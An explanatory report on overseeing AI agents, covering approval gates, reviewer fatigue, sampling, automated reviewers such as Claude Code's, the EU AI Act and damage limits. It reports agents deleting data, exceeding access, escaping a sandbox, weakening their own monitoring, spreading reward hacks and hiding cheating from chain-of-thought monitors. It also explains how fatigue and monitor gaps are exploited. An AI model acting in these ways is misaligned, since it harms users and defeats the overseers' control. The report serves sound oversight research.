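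Turan then set a penalty of 1 for escalating a safe or forbidden action to a person, and 50 for letting a forbidden one run. If an action is either safe or forbidden, and has probability q of being forbidden, allowing it carries an average penalty of 50q, so the program should allow it only if q is below 2%. With these penalties, the lowest-penalty policy for the smaller of two models was to escalate everything, and the larger model could safely allow only a few actions. The result depends on the chosen penalties and on a test set in which two thirds of the actions are dangerous. In ordinary work, a program should be able to allow far more actions.

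In a Utah state pilot, an AI system handles real requests to renew existing prescriptions. ICT&health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to physicians, for reasons such as missing laboratory tests. Physicians considered 69% of the referrals appropriate. They agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, and with 97% after a second physician's review. At these rates, a doctor who saw only the referrals would review 28 of every 100 requests, about nine of which did not clearly need review, and would not see between two and six renewals that a colleague might have questioned.

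Actions that score below the threshold run without review, so a harmful series of steps can get through if each step looks harmless on its own. For example, an agent might read a password, write it to a file and then publish the file. Turan also points out that an agent in this system is only configured to ask permission, so the gate doesn't check anything the agent does by another route. A gate that controls the agent's only access to its tools doesn't have this weakness.

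### Rationing requests to a tiring reviewer

The threshold also determines how tired the reviewer becomes. Turan simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first C requests and then gets worse. After n requests, the chance of catching a dangerous action is:

reliability = the larger of 0.2 and 1 − 0.02 × (n − C), for n above C

With a C of 25, reliability drops to 50% at the 50th request and reaches its minimum of 20% at the 65th. Turan tried different thresholds and recorded the share of dangerous actions that the program allowed or the simulated reviewer missed.

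| Requests before tiring (C) | Safest share to escalate | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The method is to choose the threshold that lets the least danger through, given how much the reviewer can handle. For all three simulated reviewers, that meant leaving at least a quarter of the actions to the program. The risk scores came from real models and the labels from Turan, but no human reviewer took part. As Turan acknowledges, the benefit of asking reviewers less often follows from the assumption that people tire quickly. The formula also doesn't account for rest.

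Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of dangerous actions at first and a smaller share as requests accumulated, whereas Turan's simulated reviewer starts at 100%. If agents take 1,000 actions, ten of them dangerous, a person who has to approve all 1,000 and catches 5% of the dangerous ones will stop an average of 0.5. If a program instead sends the person only 40 actions, including eight of the dangerous ones, and the person catches 17%, they will stop an average of about 1.4. That is nearly three times as many, but more than eight of the ten still get through. People might read more carefully if requests were rare, but the experiment didn't test that.

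An attacker could exploit fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many routine ones. Turan also simulated this, with a C of 25. When the program escalated 88% of routine actions, an attack hidden among 50 of them had a 40% chance of getting past the reviewer. When it escalated 26%, the attack began to succeed only at about 100 routine actions, so an attacker can still get through by adding more. A higher escalation threshold also makes it easier to design an action that never reaches the reviewer.

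### Approving a plan before the run

With plan approval, a person reads one proposal for each task. At 30 seconds an action, one person would need the full eight hours to review the 960 actions that the earlier agent took in that time. A ten-minute read of its plan would take about 2% of that time. If tasks get longer but plans don't, review time per task stays the same as the number of actions grows.

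People also seem to engage more with plans than with individual permission requests. Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans, compared with 3% of permission requests. Anthropic doesn't say why users rejected the plans, and many may have wanted a different approach, so the 39% is not comparable with the 13.6% of testers who caught a dangerous command. Planting dangerous steps in plans would show whether reviewers notice them.

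Even a careful reviewer can judge only what an agent's plan mentions. Anthropic describes an agent inside the company that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. An automated check stopped the attempt. A person asked to approve a plan to put the report on the internal drive would have had no reason to object. The PocketOS deletion also followed an unexpected obstacle.

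A company can deal with this by making the agent ask again before it uses a tool, destination or permission that the plan doesn't list. Software can enforce such a list, but it can do little to enforce a plan that only says "fix the failing tests", which permits almost anything. The extra requests also take up reviewers' time. Reviewing five departures from the plan, at two minutes each, would double the ten minutes spent on the original approval.

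### Checking a random sample afterwards

Sampling leaves agents free to act and sends a person a random selection of finished actions. If the person checks a share p of all actions, each bad action escapes with probability 1 − p. For k bad actions, sampled independently:

chance of examining at least one = 1 − (1 − p)^k

| Share checked | 1 bad action | 10 bad actions | 100 bad actions | 500 bad actions |
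|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | 99% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 20% | 20% | 89% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Sampling catches errors that an agent repeats, but it usually misses rare, serious ones. If an agent regularly miscalculates refunds, a 1% sample will probably include one of the mistakes before long. The same sample has a 99% chance of missing a single database deletion, and reviewing the deletion afterwards wouldn't restore the data.

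The number of actions checked matters more for finding recurring faults than the share checked. If 1% of actions are bad, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of including at least one bad action, whether the agents took 30,000 actions or 3 million. A fixed team can therefore keep detecting a common fault as output grows, but the fault does more damage before anyone sees it. If the team takes a day to make 300 checks, agents that take 30,000 actions a day will take 300 bad ones in that time, while agents that take 3 million will take 30,000.

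If reviewers sample 1% of an agent's actions, the agent will take an average of 100 bad actions by the time a reviewer examines one. A company may be able to accept this delay if each bad action is a mistaken $20 refund, for a total loss of about $2,000, but not if each one sends a customer's medical records to a stranger.

These figures hold only if the reviewer recognises every bad action in the sample. If they recognise only a share r, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − p × r)^k. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment fixed 39% of the silent defects. At that rate, the chance of catching at least one of 100 bad actions in a 1% sample drops from 63% to 32%. At 13.6%, the rate for Anthropic's testers, it would be 13%. Those testers were answering live requests during other work, and someone whose only job is to check a sample might do much better.

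Averages can also hide faults that reviewers almost never recognise. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, the success rate was 8% on the hardest task and 75% on the easiest. If an agent took 100 bad actions and reviewers checked 1% of all its actions, they would have an 8% chance of finding at least one bad action at the lower rate and a 53% chance at the higher. Checking more actions won't help a reviewer who doesn't know that a certain type of payment is illegal.

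Reviewers must also choose whether to sample single actions or whole runs. A reviewer who sees a single action may lack the context, such as the instruction that forbade it, to recognise it as bad. Sampling whole runs supplies that context, but 100 bad actions in one run then give reviewers one chance to find a problem instead of 100.

### Weighting the sample by risk

A company can improve its chances of catching bad actions by checking riskier ones more often. Suppose its agents take 10,000 actions a day and reviewers can check 100. A program marks 500 actions as risky, and these include 80% of the bad ones. If reviewers check 75 of the marked actions and 25 of the others, they review 15% of the marked actions and about 0.26% of the others.

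If there is one bad action, the chance of examining it rises from 1% to 12% for the same effort. If there are ten, eight of them in the risky group, the chance of examining at least one rises from 10% to 73%. The program doesn't need to be very accurate for this to work, because a false alarm only uses one check and doesn't stop an agent.

Without the 25 checks on apparently safe actions, nobody would find out what the program is missing. Any estimate of how common bad actions are also has to weight the results of these checks correctly, because one bad action found in the risky group stands for about seven, while one found among the rest stands for 380. A reviewer who just counts the bad actions found will badly underestimate how many the program misses.

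In this example, even a weighted sample has an 88% chance of missing a single bad action. For the few actions that nobody can undo, requiring approval beforehand is still a better use of the reviewer's time.

### Loosening oversight in stages

A company can start with approval and move to sampling as evidence accumulates. Utah is trying this with a system that prescribes acne treatments. The state authorised Nolla Health to let its AI issue first prescriptions to adults, in a pilot that began in October 2026. The AI uses face scans and structured clinical data to choose from preapproved topical treatments, and doesn't treat severe acne.

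ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) reports the company's description of three stages of physician review. Two physicians independently approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. The AI then prescribes directly for up to 500 patients, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. In the third stage, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case involving an escalation or side effect. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the same sequence, but with one physician in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and weekly samples in the third.

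According to ABC News's figures, each prescription gets two physician reviews in the first stage and one in the second. In the third, physicians review a sample weighted by risk, made up of about a tenth of prescriptions plus the problem cases. A wrong prescription that causes a reported side effect always gets a review, but one that doesn't work has a one-in-ten chance of review unless the patient complains.

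To advance to the next stage, the system needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. The first two stages last at least four and eight weeks. If one patient in 100 had a serious reaction, there would still be a 37% chance of seeing none in the first 100 patients, but less than a 1% chance of seeing none in 500. The second stage therefore provides much stronger evidence of safety than the first, but by then patients are receiving prescriptions that no physician has approved.

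The agreement condition depends on how often physicians agree with each other. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* asks companies to compare disagreement between the AI and reviewers with a measured baseline of disagreement between people. In the renewal pilot, a second physician's review raised agreement from 91% to 97%, which shows why this comparison is useful. Whether a system passes a 95% test could depend on how strict or attentive one doctor is.

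Thresholds can be stricter where mistakes are more dangerous. In a pilot of AI prescription renewals by the company Legion, a physician reviews the first 250 requests beforehand, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires agreement above 98%. The next 1,000 are reviewed afterwards and need agreement above 99%, followed by monthly random samples. Legion's system must also pass a patient to a clinician immediately if it detects signs such as suicidality or mania.

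Relaxing human review in stages suits jobs where new cases closely resemble earlier ones. A coding agent's work may vary much more. It might fix a login page one day and move a customer database the next, and success at the first task is little evidence that it will succeed at the second. A company that adopts this approach for such an agent would need separate stages for different kinds of work. It would also have to return to an earlier stage after changing the model, because the earlier results came from the old one.

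### What Article 14 asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. The oversight measures must fit the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and to stop the system. They should stay aware of automation bias, which the article specifically mentions. Under Article 26, organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

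These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them in July. The new date for stand-alone high-risk systems is 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) gives 2028 as the expected year for the whole Act to be in effect.

Article 14 doesn't mention sampling, and it doesn't generally require a person to approve every decision. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. In most such uses, two people must separately confirm each match before anyone acts on it, so reviewing only a sample of matches isn't enough.

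For other systems, sampling alone is probably not enough. A person who examines 1% of decisions a week later can't disregard or stop the other 99%. Sampling is easier to justify when combined with live monitoring, a way to stop the software and a way to reverse decisions. It can also reveal patterns that individual approval can't. A recruiter who approves rejections one at a time may see nothing wrong with any of them, while a sample of several hundred could show that the software marks down applicants from one neighbourhood.

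Approval doesn't automatically satisfy the article either, because the oversight has to be effective. A company would struggle to defend an approval step whose reviewers stop 5% of dangerous actions, even if it recorded a human decision for every action. No court has had to decide how effective oversight must be, since the duties haven't started. Whichever design a company uses, it will have a stronger case if it can show how many planted errors its reviewers caught.

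## Automated reviewers

An automated reviewer is a model or program that checks another agent's actions and allows, blocks or escalates them. The check that replaced most approval requests in Claude Code is one example. Automated reviewers work as fast as the agents, and a company can add them as quickly as it adds agents. How much human review they can replace depends on how often they are wrong and whether they make mistakes in the same cases as the agents they check.

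### How Claude Code's reviewer decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system in which fixed rules allow read-only actions and edits inside the project folder, which a developer can undo. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a language model for a decision. The version described uses Sonnet 4.6.

The reviewer gets the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's written reasoning so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user has already agreed. It also removes the results of actions, because a file or web page may contain an attacker's instructions. A separate program scans those results before the agent reads them.

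Some cases are harder to judge when the reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's reasoning or the results of those actions. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up the number or invented it. Still, the reviewer did worse in Anthropic's tests when it also got the reasoning and results. When it got only the actions, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

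The reviewer applies more than 20 rules about what to block, such as mass deletions and sending internal data outside the company, and then applies a few exceptions. It also decides whether the user authorised the particular action. For example, a request to "clean up old branches" doesn't authorise deleting the shared copies of those branches. The first stage outputs a single token, block or allow, and is instructed to lean towards blocking. A second stage runs only if the first chooses to block, and it reasons through the case in writing.

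A blocked agent gets the reason and an instruction to look for a safer route. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the program asks a person to step in, or shuts the agent down if no user is available. Most false alarms therefore make the agent try again without taking up a person's time. Anthropic reports that the reviewer stopped one agent inside the company from killing processes across about 2,000 pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs software. The agent had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips.

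### Published error rates

The first five rows of this table come from Anthropic. The last comes from BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, which summarises a stress test by researchers at ETH Zurich and HKUST, a university in Hong Kong.

| Test | Cases | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions from staff's sessions | 10,000 | | 0.4% |
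| Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | 17% | |
| Artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% | |
| Dangerous commands from the experiment with testers | 1,053 | 11% | |
| Artificial attacks by an outside firm | not stated | 7% | |
| Actions following ambiguous requests | 253 | 81% | 19.8% |

Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number". It is based on only 52 actions, so the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the history of a shared project.

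The stress test targeted this weakness. Its 128 scenarios covered four jobs, such as deleting old branches and restarting a service, and varied how specific the request was and how much damage a mistake could do. Claude Code took 253 actions, and another Claude model labelled each as harmful or harmless, with some human checking. The reviewer let through 115 of the 142 harmful actions (81%) and blocked 22 of the 111 harmless ones. The researchers chose requests that were hard to interpret, so this miss rate doesn't predict the rate in ordinary work. But people often give vague instructions, and a company whose staff do so should expect a higher miss rate than Anthropic's 17%.

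Apollo Research, an AI safety firm, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic then improved the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information, such as whether a code repository was public. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across all attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, according to Anthropic.

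Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. Users often chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Neither of Anthropic's accounts gives the delay in seconds. The delay is probably short for most actions, because many never reach the reviewing model and most of the rest need only a one-token answer. If a check took one second, an agent that acts every 30 seconds would slow down by about 3%. The extra tokens cost so little that Anthropic stopped charging subscribers for them in August 2026.

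### What it costs to read everything

In the earlier example, an agent's task cost $1, and paying a person to read its 50,000 tokens of output cost $125. Suppose a cheaper model reviews the output instead, at a price of $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written. Reading the whole output once costs 5 cents, and writing a 500-token report adds a quarter of a cent.

Checking each action before it runs costs more, because the reviewer must reread the history each time. If the task has 60 actions of equal length, the reviewer reads about 1.5 million tokens in total, nearly all of them more than once. Providers charge less for text that a model has recently processed. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, reports in its article *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google raised this discount to 95% for that model. The table assumes the same discount for the cheaper model and leaves out the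 cost of that model's short answers.

| Method | Cost per task | Share of the agent's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Model reads the output once, afterwards | $0.05 | 5% |
| Model checks every action, no discount | $1.53 | 153% |
| Model checks every action, 95% discount on repeated text | $0.12 | 12% |
| Person reads the output once | $125 | 12,500% |

Without the discount, checking every action would cost more than the agent's own work. The cost also depends on what the reviewer has to read. If the agent read 500,000 tokens of files and web pages and the reviewer had to read them too, a single pass would cost 55 cents.

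When inference prices fall, automated review gets cheaper along with the agents' work, but human review does not. If the prices of agent work and automated review both drop to a fifth, the same budget pays for five times as many tasks and for checks on all of them, and the checks still cost 12% as much as the agents.

A much cheaper reviewer may be only slightly less capable than the agent. Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 53 on its index of intelligence tests, at $3.26 per task. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 52 and cost about 74 cents. For tasks like these, a company could have Sol redo all of Astra's work from scratch and compare the answers, which would add 23% to the cost. The two models would still sometimes give the same wrong answer.

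### False alarms among a million actions

Harmful actions are rare, so even an accurate reviewer raises mostly false alarms. Suppose agents take a million actions a day, ten of them harmful, and the reviewer catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest:

real alerts = 10 × 0.9 = 9

false alerts = 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

Fewer than one in 100 alerts is real. If a person reviews them all at two minutes each, the work takes 34 hours a day, more than four people's full working time. Raising the catch rate barely helps, because even a perfect rate would add only one real alert. Lowering the false alarm rate to 0.01% would help far more, because the person would then get about 100 false alerts along with nine real ones.

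A second stage can examine the flagged actions more carefully. Suppose it keeps 90% of the real alerts and clears 95% of the false ones.

| | One stage | Two stages |
|---|---|---|
| Real alerts that reach a person | 9 | 8.1 |
| False alerts that reach a person | 1,000 | 50 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 0.9% | 14% |
| Harmful actions missed | 1 | 1.9 |
| Hours of human review | 34 | 1.9 |

At the cheaper model's prices, the second stage costs at most 3.5 cents per alert, or $35 a day, to read 25,000 tokens of history and write 2,000 tokens of reasoning. The first stage costs about $2,000 a day because it checks all million actions. The main drawback of the second stage is that it lets nearly twice as many harmful actions through.

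These assumptions are close to what Anthropic measured. Its second stage cut false alarms from 8.5% of harmless actions to 0.4%, but raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. However, Anthropic's first stage blocked actions much more readily than one with only 0.1% false alarms, which would already have let the easy harmless actions through. It might therefore be hard for a second stage to remove 95% of the remaining false alarms.

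At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a million actions a day would produce 4,000 false alerts, which would take a person 133 hours to review. Claude Code avoids this by sending each block back to the agent instead of to a person. But an agent that takes one action every 30 seconds would still get an average of 20 false blocks in 5,000 actions, or about 42 hours, which is enough to trigger the limit that brings in a person.

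When a reviewer blocks an action and lets the agent continue, the agent also gets another chance to do something harmful. If each of three attempts independently had a 17% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 43%. Repeated attempts at the same action are probably similar, so the true figure should be lower, but it will still be above 17% if the agent keeps trying.

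Two-stage review greatly reduces the number of alerts that reach a person, but that number still grows in proportion to the number of actions. At ten million actions a day, the two-stage design would send a person about 580 alerts, or 19 hours of work, each day. To keep false alerts at 50 a day, the false alarm rate would have to fall tenfold.

### When reviewers miss the same things

A second reviewer helps most when it fails in different cases from the first. If both miss a share m of harmful actions, and the correlation between their misses is r, then:

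share that both miss = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

Suppose two automated reviewers each miss 10% of the actions they should flag. If their misses are uncorrelated, only 1% of those actions get past both. If they always miss the same actions, 10% get past both, and the second reviewer adds nothing. At a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% get past both, which is more than five times what a company would expect if it multiplied the two miss rates together.

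Anthropic's experiment with testers shows that even people and a model tend to miss some of the same dangerous commands. The automated reviewer missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those. If the misses had been unrelated, the testers would have refused about 16, given their overall refusal rate of 13.6%. Some commands probably looked less dangerous than others. Two models with similar training may share more misses, and a company can measure this by giving both the same planted cases.

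### Teams that check less

Agents may also check less when they work together. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams built from the same model, using five Claude models and typically about 30 runs of each arrangement. In one task, the agents wrote software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less.

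No software could both catch 95% of the cases and stay within the cost limit. Catching 95% of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients means treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Discharging the other 73 costs $500 each, so the average is at least $1,445 per patient, which is above the limit. The test therefore measured how much safety agents gave up to save money.

Each team had eight programmers and a manager, which divided the job into eight parts. With Mythos Preview, the strongest model, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about one and five points for the other two models. In a second task, building a news recommender that avoided misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A company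 therefore can't predict how safely a team will work by testing its model as a single agent, or by testing a team on one other task.

In the sepsis task, teams were less likely to test the finished software on real data, and so less likely to discover that it missed patients. When they did, they were less likely to try to fix it. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, because each member leaves the problem to somebody else. Across the five models, the average gap was 24 percentage points. It shrank to four after Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for whether anyone had tested the software, found harm and tried to fix it. These behaviours statistically account for 84% of the gap, but that doesn't prove they caused it, and the link was weaker in the news task.

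Adding reviewers to the team didn't reliably help. Srinivasan and colleagues tried giving every programmer a reviewer, having programmers review each other, and having the manager review everything, each with and without instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy was making one programmer responsible for the safety of the finished system, with authority to change any part of it, and having the manager write a safety specification for everyone.

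An automated reviewer that approves one part at a time could make the same mistake, since the whole system can fail even when every part passes. The reviewer needs to test the finished product and be able to block it. The study covers only Claude models and goals that conflict by design, so the gaps may be smaller in ordinary work.

### Cheating that spreads despite rejection

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied how agents respond to each other's cheating. The 17 experiments used about 20,000 agents, most running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent got a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed. Agents had instructions not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. An agent cheated if it wrote code that gave the wrong answer the test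 expected.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In the team experiments, agents could open a file of their teammates' earlier submissions. Software labelled each submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The software was a very simple automated reviewer, and when it accepted a cheat, the damage went beyond that one submission because other agents took the label as permission to cheat.

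Vaid then had an AI reviewer decide which submissions to accept. The reviewer ran the same model as the workers, but approved only one of 172 cheats. This is good evidence that a model that sometimes cheats as a worker can still recognise cheating as a reviewer.

Of the 172 workers who then saw the cheat, 59 copied it, although the record nearly always showed that the reviewer had rejected it. One likely reason is that they could still see code in the record that would pass the test. A company that stores rejected work where other agents can read it may be spreading the methods it is trying to stop. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the shared record would help.

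In another experiment, Vaid arranged agents in networks of 256. Each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and nothing was labelled. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, only 12% were cheating after three rounds.

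Warnings worked much better before the cheat had been accepted. In a separate test, 20% of agents cheated after a warning when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when it was labeled "accepted". A reviewer that corrects its mistakes later is therefore less useful than one that decides before other agents see the work. Reversing an acceptance after an audit only reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

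The results varied a lot between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and used only programming problems with a faulty test, so the figures don't measure how often cheating would start or spread in a company's ordinary work.

### Reviewers that read the agent's reasoning

Some reviewers read what a model writes as it works through a problem. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* explains that this can reveal bad intentions before the model acts, but only if the text reflects how the model reaches its decisions. Training that penalises bad reasoning can teach a model to leave it out of the text and still behave badly.

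Google found signs of this in a small training run that wasn't part of any production model (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026). The training put pressure on the model's written reasoning as well as its solutions. Over the run, words associated with cheating became 61% less common, but features of the solutions associated with cheating became 26% more common. The share of cheats that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

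A reviewer that relied on the model's mentions of cheating could have caught at most 89% of the cheats at the start and 64% at the end. It would have raised fewer alarms per solution, so the problem would have seemed to be shrinking. In a comparable run where the training process couldn't see the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline.

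Other developers have made the same mistake. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes several such incidents at Anthropic ("CoT" means chain of thought, the model's written reasoning). It also reports that Anthropic doesn't rely much on reading this reasoning when it assesses risk. Earlier studies had conflicting results on whether training makes reasoning less useful for monitoring, so Google's figures may not apply to other models or kinds of training.

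Claude Code's reviewer avoids this problem because it never reads the agent's reasoning. But it may miss a harmful plan whose steps look innocent, even when reading the reasoning might reveal the plan. Anthropic therefore describes the two kinds of monitoring as complementary.

In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened their own safety monitoring. A reviewer gives little protection if the agents it checks can change its settings. The rules for Claude Code's reviewer require it to block attempts to turn off logging or edit the agent's own permissions, but keeping those controls on a system the agent can't reach is safer.

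### Whether automated review excuses unsafe deployment

A stronger objection is that automated review gives companies an excuse to deploy systems that aren't ready. Futurium's *AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers*, an opinion piece by a member of an EU discussion forum, describes how this could happen. A company deploys unreliable agents that work too fast for people to check. It treats the resulting failures as a shortage of oversight and buys automated reviewers built from similar models. When the reviewers report no problems, the company uses their reports to justify deploying more agents, although nobody has checked whether the reports are true.

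The piece compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when issuers paid the agencies that rated their investments. Anthropic has a conflict of interest because it sells Claude Code, supplies its reviewer and published most of the figures in the table above. The outside stress test found a far higher miss rate, though on harder cases.

Better review can also increase total harm if it encourages people to use more agents. Suppose the rates of serious incidents Anthropic found in flagged sessions, 6.3% with manual approval and 2.4% with the automated reviewer, held for all sessions. A company that switched to automated review and then ran more than 2.6 times as many sessions would have more serious incidents than before. Anthropic promotes the reviewer as a way to let agents work longer without interruption.

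Other parts of the argument are weaker. The author concludes that no human review process can catch a confident AI's mistakes because one prestigious law firm filed false citations, but one case is far too little evidence for that. The author also claims that monitors built from the same models as the agents will fail in the same ways, but Vaid's reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats. Building more reliable models, as the author proposes, would help, but companies already use imperfect agents, and removing their reviewers would not make those agents safer.

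The main reply is that people can keep control of the reviewer by setting its rules, without reading every action. According to Anthropic, rules in Claude Code that forbid an action or require a person's approval apply before the reviewing model decides. Organisations also list the code repositories, storage and websites they trust. A company can therefore require a person to approve all deletions from a live database, even those the model would classify as harmless.

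People can also audit the reviewer, and this work needn't grow with the number of agents. If auditors plant 300 harmful actions and the reviewer catches 270, its catch rate on such cases is about 90%, give or take 3.4 percentage points. That margin is the same whether the agents take a million actions a day or a billion. The audit covers only the kinds of harm the auditors thought of, so they need to add new cases after each incident. An audit by an outsider would be more convincing than one by the company that sells the reviewer.

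Finally, people can decide the hard cases, as long as the automated reviewer doesn't send them more than they can read carefully. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. But these measures answer the objection only if the people involved can slow or stop deployment. If an audit shows that the reviewer misses 30% of planted cases and the company keeps adding agents anyway, the company is using automated review as an excuse, and the objection holds.

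## Limits, delays, reversal and stop controls

A company that can't inspect every action can still limit the damage that unreviewed actions do. For a fault that repeats, a rough estimate is:

harm ≈ actions per second × share harmful × harm per action × stopping time

Suppose that 1% of the earlier fleet's 600 actions an hour are wrong, each wrong action costs $20 to put right, and the company takes a day to stop the fault. The harm is 1/6 of an action per second × 0.01 × $20 × 86,400 seconds, or $2,880. If the fleet speeds up to 12,000 actions an hour, the same fault costs $57,600. To keep the harm at $2,880, the company would have to stop the fault within 72 minutes or cut the action rate, the error rate or the repair cost to a twentieth.

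| Design | What it mainly reduces | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Share harmful, harm per action | Agents stop when they lack access they need |
| Rate limits | Actions per second | Busy periods take longer |
| Spending limits | Total harm, whatever the stopping time | Work stops at the limit until somebody raises it |
| Test environments | Harm per action | Finished work needs an extra step to go live |
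| Waiting periods | The part of the stopping time that does damage | Each delayed step adds the full wait |
| Backups and undo | Harm per action | Very little |
| Automatic pauses and stop controls | Stopping time | Agents sit idle during false alarms |

### Where the formula fails

In the formula, harm builds up at a steady rate, but one irreversible action can do all the damage at once. At the rate Anthropic found, the earlier fleet takes about five irreversible actions an hour. If one in 10,000 of those is a disaster, the company can expect a disaster about every 12 weeks of continuous running. At 12,000 total actions an hour, it can expect one every four days. The time it takes to stop the agents doesn't affect these figures. The company can only prevent the action, check it beforehand or make it reversible.

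Harm can also continue after the agent stops, for example if it has published a password. The harm per action can vary too. If an agent leaks a customer list by email, the first email does nearly all the damage. A few duplicate orders are only a nuisance, but 10,000 could empty a warehouse.

### Narrow permissions

An agent that answers questions about deliveries needs to read orders but not change them. If its account is read-only, the database will reject any attempt to cancel an order. Permissions can also be limited to certain records and set to expire. An agent with ten minutes' access to one customer's record can do much less damage than one with permanent access to a million records. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists fewer "standing privileges", meaning access that stays in force whether or not anyone needs it, among the changes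 to its research systems.

An agent with narrow permissions has to stop and wait whenever it needs more access. People who tire of approving requests may grant broad access once and forget about it, much as many Claude Code users allowed the agent to run programs that can do almost anything.

Access limits also fail when a credential gives more access than its owner realises. The PocketOS agent deleted the database through a connection unrelated to its task. Two harmless permissions can be dangerous together, since an agent that can read private files and send email can leak the files. A skilled agent may also get into a system without permission. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its model exploited an Australian government server "without a private account or password".

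### Spending and rate limits

A rate limit only slows the losses from a fault. When nobody is watching, a limit on the total is needed to cap them, as in the earlier example of the looping refund agent.

Spending limits on individual agents become weaker as the number of agents grows. Ten thousand agents with a $50 limit each can spend $500,000. A shared budget solves this if the software reserves the money before each payment. Otherwise, 100 agents could check a shared balance of $100 at the same moment, all pass the check, and spend $100 each, for a total of $10,000.

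A daily limit slows legitimate work most on unusual days, when customers may need that work most. A shop that normally refunds $800 a day will hit a $1,000 limit after one bad delivery. A limit on the number of actions can also let through large ones, since an agent allowed ten deletions a day can delete ten databases.

### Test environments

In a test environment, or sandbox, an agent works on a copy of a system and can't affect the real one. The agent may make thousands of mistakes there, but a reviewer needs to check only the finished work before it goes live.

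In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of an internal security test and into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In response, OpenAI now requires stronger isolation for any research job that runs code written by a model. It also designs its network barriers so that breaking into one job or service does not by itself open a route to the internet.

The company says this caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It paused research runs that could execute code or use internet tools, then examined each type of work before letting it resume. By mid-August, a significant number of jobs involving its Astra models were still on hold.

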